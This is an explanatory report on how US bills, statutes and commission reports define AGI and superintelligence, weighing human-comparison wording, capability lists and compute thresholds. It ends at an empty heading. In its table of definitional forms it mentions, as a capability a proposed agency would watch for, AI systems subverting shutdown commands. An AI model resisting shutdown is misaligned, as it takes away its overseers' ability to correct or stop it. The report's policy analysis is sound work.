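# How laws and official reports define AGI and superintelligence

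## What a legal definition of AGI has to do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that performs about as well as people across most or all cognitive tasks, unlike a program that does one thing, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means a system that outperforms people across that same range. Both terms come from researchers and philosophers. Since 2016, legislators and officials have used them in a small number of bills, statutes, commission reports and government documents. A few of those texts define the terms, but several do not. Most of the laws in force that cover the strongest AI systems use neither term.

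The phrase "artificial general intelligence" had two meanings almost from the start. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces it to Mark Gubrud, who in 1997 used it for systems that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could stand in for human intelligence in nearly any operation. Shane Legg, one of the paper's authors, coined the phrase independently in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. That book defined an AGI without reference to human ability, as a system with some self-understanding and self-control that could solve varied problems and learn to solve problems new to it. The legal definitions mostly follow Gubrud in comparing the machine with people.

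### Three definitions from outside the law

OpenAI defined AGI in its 2018 charter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence in a 2014 book, and Wikipedia's article on the subject quotes his wording. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to write a testable definition. The paper's thirty-three authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

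| Who | Term | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" |
| Bostrom, as Wikipedia quotes him | Superintelligence | a mind of any kind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AGI | a system at least equal to a "well-educated adult" in "cognitive versatility and proficiency" |

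To apply OpenAI's definition, which is about work, an official would need to know what people do for pay, how much each kind of work is worth, and whether a machine does it better. Much paid work is physical, so a system with no body might never qualify. OpenAI also requires autonomy, which neither Bostrom nor Hendrycks and colleagues mention. Bostrom set a much higher bar, requiring the machine to exceed people "greatly" and in nearly every domain. Wikipedia gives the chess program Fritz as an example that falls short, because it outperforms people only at chess.

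Only the 2025 paper includes a test. Hendrycks and colleagues used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists based on a century of test results, to split intelligence into ten components: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. Each component counts for 10 percent of the score. Graders give the AI system tasks like those psychologists give to people, and a system that scores 100 percent counts as AGI. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, its 2025 model, scored 57 percent. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage.

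Even this scoring method leaves more room for judgment than a court would want. The paper expects different graders to arrive at different scores, and it calls the equal weights one choice among many. It also warns that a system that scored 90 percent overall but zero on memory storage would be badly impaired.

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend entirely on the definition chosen. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test one claim against five families of definition. The claim was that current systems are already AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance supported it. Those based on graded levels of capability, psychological testing and the efficiency of learning new skills did not, and economic definitions were inconclusive without data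 on machines replacing workers. These differences did not depend on any dispute about the facts of the systems. One author did all the selecting and scoring, so this is more a demonstration than a finding.

### From a description to a legal test

A company can work with a loose definition of AGI and later give the term less importance. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rewrote the company's principles that year with less emphasis on AGI. When money depends on whether a system counts as AGI, people want a numerical threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft have considered AGI to be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Profit can be verified, but they point out that it has little to do with general intelligence, since the iPhone also earned billions.

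A legal definition of AGI has to let people tell whether the law covers a given system, preferably before anyone builds or releases it. A developer needs to know whether it must get a licence before it pays for a training run, and an official needs something to inspect. Years later, a judge may have to decide whether the company broke the law. If the penalty is prison, a court can strike down wording that is too vague.

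*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) uses EU and American legal principles to list requirements for legal definitions. A definition should cover all the systems that need regulation and no others. It should be precise enough to give a clear yes or no, and people without expert knowledge should be able to apply it, at least in principle. Officials should be able to apply it with little effort, using information they typically have. It should also remain usable as technology advances. Schuett doubted that anyone could define the generality of AGI in a way that meets these requirements, mainly because he expected the definition to be too vague. He suggested that legislators instead name particular abilities that could lead to AGI, such as a system's ability to improve itself repeatedly.

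Schuett considered the objection that "AI" needs no precise legal definition because laws are full of imprecise words and courts cope with them. He answered that some words are vaguer than others and that "AI" is among the vaguest. Leaving the matter to judges would only change who has to define the term. The same answer applies to AGI.

A poor definition does more damage when the term is operative, meaning that it triggers a duty, a ban or a penalty, than when it is descriptive. Descriptive terms appear only in the findings at the head of a bill or in a list of things that an agency must study and report on. "Artificial superintelligence" is operative in the plan that Sanders and Casar set out in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in September 2026. The plan would ban anyone from developing or deploying it, and a person who tried would face up to 20 years in prison.

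The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also defines artificial superintelligence, but uses the term only to describe what the Department of Energy must study and plan for. The duty to take part in government testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day, is tied to a different term, "advanced artificial intelligence system". The word "superintelligence" is even further from having legal effect in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a Sanders bill that would halt the construction of new data centers. In the draft, it appears before the moratorium provision, in a quotation from researchers and technology leaders who want to prohibit superintelligence.

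### Five ways to draw the line

Drafters have used five forms, often several in the same bill.

| Form | How it draws the line | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | By how a system performs next to people | Sanders and Casar: abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" over a broad range of tasks |
| Capability list | By named abilities | Sanders and Casar: a new agency would look for abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
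| Compute proxy | By the amount of computation in training | Hawley–Blumenthal bill: more than 10^26 operations |
| Deferral | By a later decision | Hawley–Blumenthal bill: the Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition of the operative term, which needs Congress's approval |
| Use without definition | Not at all | Hawley–Blumenthal bill: AI advances toward "human-level capabilities in virtually all domains", a phrase that none of the bill's fifteen definitions explains |

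The compute proxy is the only one of these that a developer can apply before training starts. A human comparison or a capability list needs a system to test, which is awkward for a law that forbids building that system.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). American and European rules have set thresholds at 10^26 and 10^25 FLOP, respectively. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip for AI work, can do 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^26 would take roughly 10,000 of these chips running for a year, and more in practice, because chips in a real training run fall short of their rated speed. The developer can estimate training compute when it plans the run, and the firm that rents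 out the chips can check the figure independently.

People can disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent more compute when they wrote. Developers have since begun running much larger reinforcement-learning phases after the main run. A recital of the EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the production of synthetic training data. A bigger problem is that compute tracks risk only loosely. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a model that would have crossed a fixed threshold one year can stay under it a few years later. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using compute as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely, then testing what those models can do.

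### What a comparison with people leaves open

A legal definition that compares machines with people is harder to apply than a threshold of 10^26 operations. The drafter has to decide which people to compare against (average, expert or best), which tasks to include, and what share of those tasks the system must handle. The drafter also has to decide whether the system must match people or exceed them, whether physical tasks count, and whether to judge the model alone or together with its tools.

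Definitions of AGI differ in which people they compare AI with. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, grade systems by depth of performance and breadth of ability. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), their upper levels are set at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults. A summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute shows a lower level for systems about as good as an unskilled human. Burnell and colleagues would instead compare AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. The choice of group can change the result. A program that translates Finnish badly would still beat almost everyone in a representative American sample, because few of them know any Finnish, but it might not beat a single translator. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of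 AI research* (2025) records an even stricter definition, under which an AI must outdo the smartest humans at every cognitive skill.

The candidate tasks range from paid work to the ten mental faculties that Burnell and colleagues list, which include social cognition and a system's knowledge of its own thinking. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) raises the objection that testers who judge by performance would have to keep adding tasks without end. A definition also has to set the share of tasks that a system must do at human level, usually "most" or "virtually all". GPT-5's results in the 2025 paper show how much this wording matters. It scored above half marks on five of the ten components, including full marks on two, and scored zero on one. If human level means full marks, GPT-5 fell far short of "most". If it means half marks, GPT-5 was one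 component short.

Burnell and colleagues rate a system on each faculty separately instead of averaging, so a score below the human median on even one counts as a significant weakness. *Defining AI Agents* describes work by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who object to sorting systems into just "narrow" and "general" and propose five levels of breadth. That is sensible for research, but a legislator writing a ban needs a single threshold for what is banned.

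In ordinary use, AGI matches human ability and superintelligence exceeds it. Sanders and Casar use "match or exceed" to define superintelligence, so their definition also covers a system that is only as good as people.

The definitions differ more openly on whether physical tasks count. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills because they want to measure the mind. According to *Defining AI Agents*, Morris and colleagues accept that physical skills make a system more general but do not require them. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* criticizes a definition by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, because the phrase "cognitive task" seems to exclude activities like walking. If a law counts physical tasks and requires a system to do nearly all of them, it would not cover a system that outperforms every lawyer and programmer but cannot do physical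 chores such as folding laundry.

Deciding how to treat tools is the hardest of these choices. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together and a result for the model alone would not show how the product performs. They acknowledge that the same model would then be rated more intelligent when someone writes better software around it. They also note that a question about a historical event does not test a system's memory if the system can look up the answer on the internet. Their partial remedy is to give the human comparison group the same tools. Hendrycks and colleagues are stricter and treat internet search as a workaround that hides a weak memory. For legislators, the difficulty is partly that tools complicate responsibility. A developer may release a model that falls below the legal threshold,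 and a customer may then add tools that bring it over. Unless the law specifies how to treat tools, it will be unclear which of them built the prohibited system.

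## The FUTURE of AI Act of 2017 and the first definition of AGI in Congress

The earliest bill in Congress to define AGI seems to be the FUTURE of AI Act, which a bipartisan group of senators and representatives introduced in December 2017. Most of its definition of AGI matches word for word a passage in a report the Obama White House published fourteen months earlier.

### The White House report of 2016

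The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, distinguished narrow AI from general AI in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Narrow AI handles specific applications, such as strategy games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition. General AI, which the report also calls AGI, is a "notional future AI system" that appears to behave at least as intelligently as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". The council saw a "broad chasm" between the two. Researchers had to develop separate methods for each narrow application, and decades of attempts to extend those methods to general intelligence had made little progress.

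The council agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away, though a footnote records forecasts ranging from 2030 to centuries in the future. It concluded that long-term worries about super-intelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". It argued that the government should adopt almost the same near-term policies whether or not those worries were justified. None of the council's recommendations depended on identifying an AGI, so it did not need a precise test and only explained a term that readers might have come across.

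### What the bill changed

On December 12, 2017, Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Ed Markey introduced the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* as S. 2217. Representative John Delaney and six colleagues introduced the House version, H.R. 4625, on the same day. FUTURE stands for "Fundamentally Understanding the Usability and Realistic Evolution". Young's office called the bill "first-of-its-kind legislation" in *Young Introduces Bill to Promote and Understand the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

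| Part of the AGI definition | White House report, 2016 | FUTURE of AI Act, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of system | "notional future AI system" | "notional future artificial intelligence system" |
| What it does | "exhibits apparently intelligent behavior" | Same words |
| How well | "at least as advanced as a person" | Same words |
| Over what range | "across the full range of cognitive tasks" | "across the range of cognitive, emotional, and social behaviors" |

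The emotional and social behaviors are new. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a briefing updated two months before, also omits them and describes general AI only in terms of cognitive tasks. The bill does not explain the addition.

### "Notional future"

Taken literally, the words "notional" and "future" exclude every system that has already been built, because something notional exists only as an idea. A developer could therefore argue that its system fell outside the definition, even if the system met every other part of it.

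A judge would probably resist that reading, since courts try to avoid interpretations that leave a law with nothing to apply to. "Future" could instead mean "after Congress passes this act", in which case a system built in 2026 could qualify. The text offers only weak support for this. Elsewhere in the bill, the drafters wrote "as of the date of the enactment of this Act" when they wanted to fix a date, but they left such words out of the AGI definition. They probably never meant the phrase as a condition. The White House report used it to indicate that no such system existed yet, and it came to look like a requirement only when the drafters moved it into a statutory definition.

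Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that four researchers at UC San Diego consider today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to be AGI "by reasonable standards". Even if they are right, the bill's definition, read literally, would still exclude these models.

### "Apparently intelligent behavior" and "a person"

Because of the word "apparently," an official can judge a machine by its behavior alone, without deciding whether it really thinks or understands anything. The Turing test, which the bill mentions in its definition of AI, is also based on behavior. A judge exchanges text messages with a person or a computer and guesses which it is. But whether a system appears intelligent depends on the observer. A fluent chatbot can impress a casual user and disappoint a specialist who spends a week looking for its mistakes. The bill does not specify an observer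 or a scale for how "advanced" a behavior is.

"A person" is just as open to interpretation, since it could mean a seven-year-old or a Nobel laureate. A court would probably read it as an ordinary adult, but the drafters could have written that, or picked a percentile as Morris and colleagues later did. The singular may also matter. No one person has the skills of every specialist, so matching one person is a lower bar than matching the specialists in every field. Because the bill requires behavior "at least as advanced", a system far beyond any human would also be an AGI, and the bill has no separate term for superintelligence.

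### Emotional and social behavior

Researchers disagree about whether emotional and social abilities belong in a definition of AGI. Burnell and colleagues include social cognition, while Hendrycks and colleagues don't test any specifically emotional or social abilities. The bill requires both, but only as behavior. A machine would not have to feel sympathy, as long as it could comfort someone about as well as a person could. It is unclear whether it must also show emotions of its own, such as anger or embarrassment.

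This addition makes the definition harder to meet but has little to do with how dangerous a system is. Suppose a system could design weapons and run a company but answered everyone in the same flat tone and never noticed when they were upset. It would meet the White House description of general AI but could fail the bill's definition. If the bill had imposed duties on AGI developers, a developer could have tried to avoid them by training its system not to show emotional behavior.

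The AGI definition does not mention physical behavior, so a system without a body could qualify more easily than under OpenAI's definition.

### Narrow AI and the five-part definition of AI

The bill's definition of narrow AI repeats the White House's four examples in the same order. The bill leaves a gap between narrow AI and AGI. A chatbot that translates, writes software and explains medical results does not address "specific application areas" in any useful sense, but if it falls short of a person in some respect, it is not AGI either. Hardly any systems fell into this gap in 2017, but the strongest AI systems of the 2020s do, unless they already count as AGI.

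The bill also defines artificial intelligence in five parts, and a system or technique needs to fit only one of them. The first part covers systems that work in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, as well as systems that learn from experience. Another covers techniques, including machine learning, that "seek to approximate some cognitive task". The other three cover systems that think like humans, systems that act like humans and systems that act rationally. These three categories come from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose scheme the White House report had summarized. The bill leaves out the textbook's category for systems that think rationally, such as logic solvers. Representative Darren Soto's AI JOBS Act, introduced a month later, included that category, according to Patent Docs, a blog by patent lawyers.

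According to one sentence in the first part, the more human-like a system is at its tasks, the more it "can be said to use artificial intelligence". Treating AI as a matter of degree may be fair as a remark about the field, but it would not help an official decide whether a law applies.

### What depended on the term

The FUTURE of AI Act would have required the Secretary of Commerce to set up an advisory committee with 19 voting members: five from universities and research, six from industry, six from civil society and two from labor organizations. The committee would have sent a report to the Secretary and to Congress within 540 days of the act becoming law, and the Secretary would then have had 90 days to add recommendations. The bill would have put no duty on anyone who builds or sells AI.

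Apart from its definition, the term AGI appears once in the bill, in a clause that requires the committee to advise on the development of AGI and narrow AI. The ten topics listed under that clause and the thirteen items the committee was to study do not mention AGI. They cover jobs, education, bias, privacy, rural communities and similar matters, and those that name the technology use only the term AI. A dispute over whether a system was an AGI would have made no difference, since the committee could have studied the system as AI anyway.

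The committee could also have revised the definitions as it saw fit, which is more discretion than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill allows. This does little harm when the term only sets the subject of a report, but few people would want an advisory committee to rewrite a term that defines a crime punishable by prison.

### How lawyers received it

Lawyers who wrote about the bill paid far more attention to "artificial intelligence" than to AGI. Weaver (2018), in *Everything Is Not Terminator*, called the legal distinction between narrow and general AI "nice but unnecessary", because he took "notional future" to mean that AGI was "not happening any time soon". He thought a broad definition of AI was sensible while the technology was changing so fast, but expected Congress to narrow it later. He wrote that a good lawyer could make the bill's definition fit a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random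 answers to questions. He praised the committee's power to revise the definitions and hoped a future AI regulator would get it too.

Blank Rome's *Congress Takes Aim at the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm's note to clients, found the AGI definition "generally consistent" with many others' view of the concept. The firm also presumed that later laws would treat narrow AI and AGI differently. If so, the wording mattered more than the bill's modest purpose suggested, because a later drafter might borrow it for a law with penalties. Techdirt's *Washington's Growing AI Anxiety* likewise warned against "prematurely enshrining a definition" of AI that could become the basis for future policy.

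Patent Docs quoted the AGI definition without criticizing it. Quartz's *US Congress is trying to define what artificial intelligence actually means* listed all five parts of the AI definition but left out AGI. None of these commentators asked which person the machine had to match or why it needed emotional behavior. They had little reason to ask, since AGI was supposedly decades away and the bill attached no duty to it.

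### What Congress kept

Neither version of the 2017 bill became law, and the Senate version never left the Commerce Committee. In April 2018, however, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) quoted the bill's definition of AI, noting that the government had no official one. That August, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 became law with a very similar definition in section 238(g). By January 2019, the Congressional Research Service was using the statute's definition instead of the bill's.

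| FUTURE of AI Act, 2017 | Section 238(g), 2018 |
|---|---|
| Works in unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight, or learns from experience | Almost the same, but the learning system must improve "when exposed to data sets" |
| May solve tasks that need human-like perception, planning or physical action | Now a separate part of the definition |
| The more human-like the system, the more it uses AI | Absent |
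| Thinks like humans | "designed to think or act like a human" |
| Acts like humans, for example by passing the Turing test | Covered by the same phrase, without the Turing test |
| Techniques that "seek to approximate some cognitive task" | Techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task" |
| Acts rationally | "designed to act rationally" |
| Separate definitions of AGI and narrow AI | Absent |

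The phrase "designed to" is an improvement because it makes the test what a machine's makers were trying to build, so nobody has to settle whether the machine actually thinks like a human. The definition is still very broad. Mark Dalton of the think tank R Street, in Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), argues that it could cover ordinary automation and doesn't specify how much human oversight is "significant". He thinks this breadth suits the Pentagon, which used the definition to coordinate programs and justify budgets. But later drafters have used it as a template, and he considers it too imprecise for regulation. Congress does not seem to have regarded the wording as final, since section 238 also required the Secretary of Defense to define AI within a year.

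Cantwell, Young and Markey tried again in May 2020 with the *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020*. It repeats the 2017 bill's AGI definition word for word, but only as text that the committee "shall consider" while it studies how to define AI, whereas the 2017 definitions applied to the whole act. The clause on advice still refers to AGI, so the bill uses the term without adopting a definition. *The FUTURE of AI Act*, a summary from Senator Maria Cantwell's office, describes a section that "sets forth" the definitions, but the introduced text has no such section. Most of the new material concerns civil rights, law enforcement and facial recognition. The Commerce Committee approved the bill with an amendment in July 2020, and it went no further.

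Congress then used none of the five parts when it defined AI in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which it passed as part of the defense act for fiscal year 2021. Section 5002, now in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2022), defines AI as a "machine-based system" that pursues "human-defined objectives" by making "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The rest of the definition, which Saint Louis University reprints in a library guide, describes how such a system perceives its surroundings, builds models from what it perceives and uses them to work out options. The definition's first sentence closely follows one that Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries* reproduces from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries.

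The definition in section 5002 does not require comparing a machine with a person. It mentions humans only as setting the objectives and supplying some of the inputs. This makes it easier to apply than the 2017 wording, but it does not distinguish a spam filter from an AGI, and the section has no separate definition of AGI. The same act provided for a National AI Advisory Committee much like the one Cantwell and Delaney had proposed. The definition of AI was still in the U.S. Code (2024) years later, and a more recent U.S. Congress bill on the website of Ted Lieu, one of the 2017 sponsors, would amend section 5002 rather than start afresh. Congress later named AGI in the defense act for 2026, again in connection with a committee, this time at the Pentagon.

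## Reports to Congress, from the AI security commission to the call for an AGI "Manhattan Project"

The 2018 defense act that put a five-part definition of AI into law also used such a definition to set the scope of a new advisory commission, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The commission's *Draft Final Report* (2021) quotes that definition in a footnote and gives one paragraph to AGI, which the definition does not mention. In 2024, a group of senators and a commission on China also advised Congress about AGI. None of these bodies could impose a duty or a penalty, so they could use the term much more loosely than people drafting a statute.

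### A goal "decades away"

Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, chaired the security commission. In the draft, the commissioners wrote that some researchers use AGI to mean "a goal of extending AI beyond narrow, vertical wedges of expertise". This describes a research goal, so an official could not use it to test whether a finished system is AGI. A chatbot that writes both poems and software already goes beyond a single area of expertise, and the commission did not say how much further it would have to go.

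For most of the paragraph, the commission preferred the phrase "more general AI", which treats generality as a matter of degree. It described a debate over whether human-like abilities would come from specific breakthroughs or from steady progress in one skill after another, without taking a side. If progress is steady, AGI may not arrive at any particular moment, and a law that took effect on its arrival would be hard to apply.

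The passage comes closest to a test when it lists abilities that people had and AI systems lacked: learning from unlabeled examples, carrying skills from one task to another, and reasoning with a large stock of common sense. A legal definition based on this list would have become outdated. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, learned from unlabeled text and could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples. The commission cited the GPT-3 paper in the same chapter as an advance that few people would have predicted five years earlier.

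In its draft, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence described breakthroughs in general AI as "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but gave no source for the forecast. The paragraph's only footnote cites two online articles about companies working on AGI. The final report followed in March 2021. Its chapter on the technology, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, has a passage with the same heading as the draft's, "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence", and the same opening sentence about AI's "narrow and deep competencies".

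The Obama White House had predicted that AGI was decades away and concluded that long-term worries about it should have little effect on policy. The commission's draft made a similar forecast but urged the United States to study more human-like systems and work toward building them, however long that took.

Some of the commission's former staff soon expected AGI much earlier. Ylli Bajraktari, its former executive director, went on to run the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private research group that Schmidt founded. In *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024) expected leaps toward a more powerful form of AI within 12 to 18 months. They thought AGI would come from larger language models, from adding abilities such as planning and memory, and from better chips, data and energy supplies. They also cited forecasts by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,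 who thought AGI could arrive as soon as 2025, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who suggested 2026 or 2027 but saw little use in fixing on a date.

In a memo on competition with China, SCSP (2025) told readers to expect "the next level of AGI" that year. The memo cites the grading scheme by Morris and colleagues, which divides AGI into levels and places the chatbots of 2023 at the lowest. "Next level" therefore meant a step up from those chatbots, not necessarily a machine that equals people at everything. For the date, the memo cites a blog post by Altman, whose company was trying to build AGI and had an interest in people believing it was close.

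### The Senate leaves the definition to its committees

In May 2024, the Senate AI Working Group (Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young) published a roadmap for AI policy. The senators took their spending target from the security commission's final report, which had proposed at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defense. They did not define AGI but asked the Senate's committees to come up with a better definition.

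Young had co-sponsored Cantwell's 2017 bill, which defined AGI, so the group had wording available. The senators may have thought it was out of date, since it treated AGI as a "notional future" system. They may also have worried that a definition with Schumer's name on it would look like the first draft of a law, since he was then the majority leader.

There are good reasons to leave defining the term to committees, which can question experts at hearings and fit the definition to a particular bill. The Armed Services Committee might need a definition that covers weapons planning, while the Commerce Committee might need one for consumer products, and the same wording may not suit both. But the committees could write conflicting definitions or none at all, and the working group could only encourage them to act.

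The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, warned that the roadmap's "deference to committees" could delay legislation until it was too late to be effective, because AI was advancing much faster than Congress works. The institute sent its own recommendations, which cover AGI under the same heading as the testing of "advanced general-purpose AI systems". A committee that wanted to move quickly could have started with those systems, since legislators can require tests of the strongest general-purpose models without first agreeing on which of them, if any, is an AGI.

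### A definition with two thresholds

In November 2024, a different advisory body, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, did offer a definition. Congress had created the commission in 2000 to follow the security side of trade with China. The first recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the commission's annual report, was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that the proposal was the top recommendation of 32.

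The commission wrote that AGI is "generally defined" as systems that fit a description with two parts.

| Part of the definition | Threshold | Closest earlier wording |
|---|---|---|
| "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" | Human level | White House report, 2016: "at least as advanced as a person" |
| "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task" | Above the best humans | Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires only "virtually all domains" |

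Read literally, the definition requires both parts, because "and" joins them. The first part is then redundant, since anything that surpasses the sharpest minds at every task is already at least as good as people. On this reading, the commission's "AGI" is what most people call superintelligence. Sanders and Casar do nearly the reverse, since their definition of superintelligence includes systems that only match people.

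The literal reading also sets a threshold that no machine could meet. A careful child can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and no system can surpass that. The same is true of any task that people already do without error, such as adding two small numbers with no time limit. Bostrom's "virtually all" avoids the problem that the commission's "every" creates. The second part also leaves out the word "cognitive", so a strict reader could include surgery and carpentry.

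"Would surpass" can be read more generously as a prediction. On that reading, an AGI is a system as good as people across all cognitive domains, and the commission expected such a system to go on to surpass the best of them. This is probably closer to what the commission meant, since "as good as" would otherwise add nothing. Judges also generally prefer interpretations in which every word has an effect. This reading still leaves open whose abilities count as "human capabilities".

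Suppose a company built a system that could do the work of a competent lawyer, chemist or programmer, but was never better than the best people in any field. The system would probably be an AGI on the generous reading, and the government's program would have reached its goal, but on the literal reading it would not have. If Congress were paying for the program, the choice of reading could affect years of funding.

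### Where the definition came from

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission gave no source in its recommendation for what it called the general definition. Only the first part of that definition comes close to general use, and even its wording varies a good deal. OpenAI's charter, for example, refers to economically valuable work. The second part matches only the strictest definitions.

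The chapter's key findings give little support for a race to AGI in particular. The findings on AI compare the two countries' chips, cloud computing, models and data, and put the United States ahead in models, but they do not mention AGI. The commission also described earlier Chinese state programs, beginning with the one that produced an atomic bomb in 1964. These programs show that Beijing can run large national projects, although the commission called the results of China's state support for technology "mixed". They are weak evidence about China's plans for AGI, because a government can invest heavily in AI for factories and weapons without trying to build a machine that equals people at everything.

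Two versions of the definition circulated in the days after the report came out. The commission's chapter has "surpass the sharpest human minds", but both MeriTalk and The Washington Times (2024) quoted the verb as "usurp". To usurp people is to take their place without any right to it. A system could surpass every judge in the country without usurping any of them, as long as people kept deciding cases. The difference had no consequences in a report, but in a statute lawyers would argue over it and would first have to establish which text was official.

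### What the recommendation would have required

The commission asked Congress for two actions. The first was to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the money to pay for them. The recommendation did not include a dollar figure.

The second was for the Secretary of Defense to give a "DX rating" to items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem". DX is the higher of two priority levels that the government can assign to its orders. A chipmaker has to fill a DX order before its ordinary commercial orders, and a company that willfully refuses can face criminal penalties.

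This is the only part of the recommendation that could have forced companies to do anything, and it does not use the term AGI. Its scope depends on what belongs to the AI "ecosystem", which the recommendation does not define. Processors for AI training clearly belong to it. Power transformers and cooling pumps might, since a data center cannot run without them. An official assigning the ratings would need a list of products much more than a definition of AGI.

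The definition would have mattered more for the contracts, because it would have determined when a company had delivered an AGI and the government had to pay. When the Manhattan Project's scientists tested a bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, observers needed no definition to tell that it had worked. With AGI, the two sides would have to agree in advance on a set of tests, a group of people to compare the system with and a passing score, none of which the commission's wording supplies.

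### What commissioners and critics argued about

Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission and an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, defended the recommendation to Reuters on historical grounds. He argued that the first countries to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. This is a reason to lead in AI generally, but it applies equally to systems that fall far short of AGI, so it does not explain why the program should aim at AGI in particular.

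Critics thought the commission had too little evidence to justify a militarized race. Some also pointed out that it could have chosen the Apollo moon program as its model instead of a secret bomb project. The choice affects how people understand the goal. One country can have a bomb while another lacks it, and "acquiring" an AGI "capability" suggests a single object of that kind. The security commission's "more general AI" suggests gradual improvement, which is harder to race toward because it has no endpoint.

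The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 did not use the term AGI. The Center Square's *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), a commentary published the same month, welcomed the omission. It called AGI an arbitrary term that might matter to industry insiders but was irrelevant to the main questions about how the country should develop and use AI. It also complained that AGI has no clear definition, and that most attempts to define it rely on a hypothetical ability to outperform people at nearly all tasks. This complaint applies well to the China commission's wording but less to the security commission's, because the security commission never claimed to mark a point that a system could reach.

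*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), by contrast, treats the choice of definition as important for strategy and policy. It separates three events that could happen years apart: a developer demonstrates a capability, companies and governments put it to use, and society changes as a result. The China commission's recommendation does not specify which of these would count as acquiring AGI. If a laboratory demonstration is enough, the United States could win the race and see little benefit for years. If the goal is widespread use, a country could win even if another demonstrated AGI first. The 2026 work also gives no date for AGI, on the grounds that current uncertainties would make any precise answer misleading. The security commission's 2021 draft expressed far more confidence, describing AGI as "decades away" without citing a source.

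In September 2025, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that works on science and security policy, held a forum in the U.S. Capitol with the Future of Life Institute. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports that participants discussed how policymakers should understand advanced AI capabilities and what warning signs might show a shift toward more general and autonomous systems. An advisory body can watch for several warning signs at once and drop those that turn out to be misleading, but a company that faces a fine needs to know in advance which signs count and who decides that they have appeared.

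## The defence act for 2026: AGI named, and a capability list beside it

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) each year to set policy for the armed forces. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1535 requires the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials to prepare for advanced AI, including AGI. It doesn't define AGI, although the bill it came from did. Section 6601 deals with protecting AI from foreign thieves. An earlier House bill on that subject listed abilities, such as skill at cyberattack, that would make an AI system dangerous in the wrong hands, but Congress passed section 6601 without the list.

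### Senator Rounds's definition

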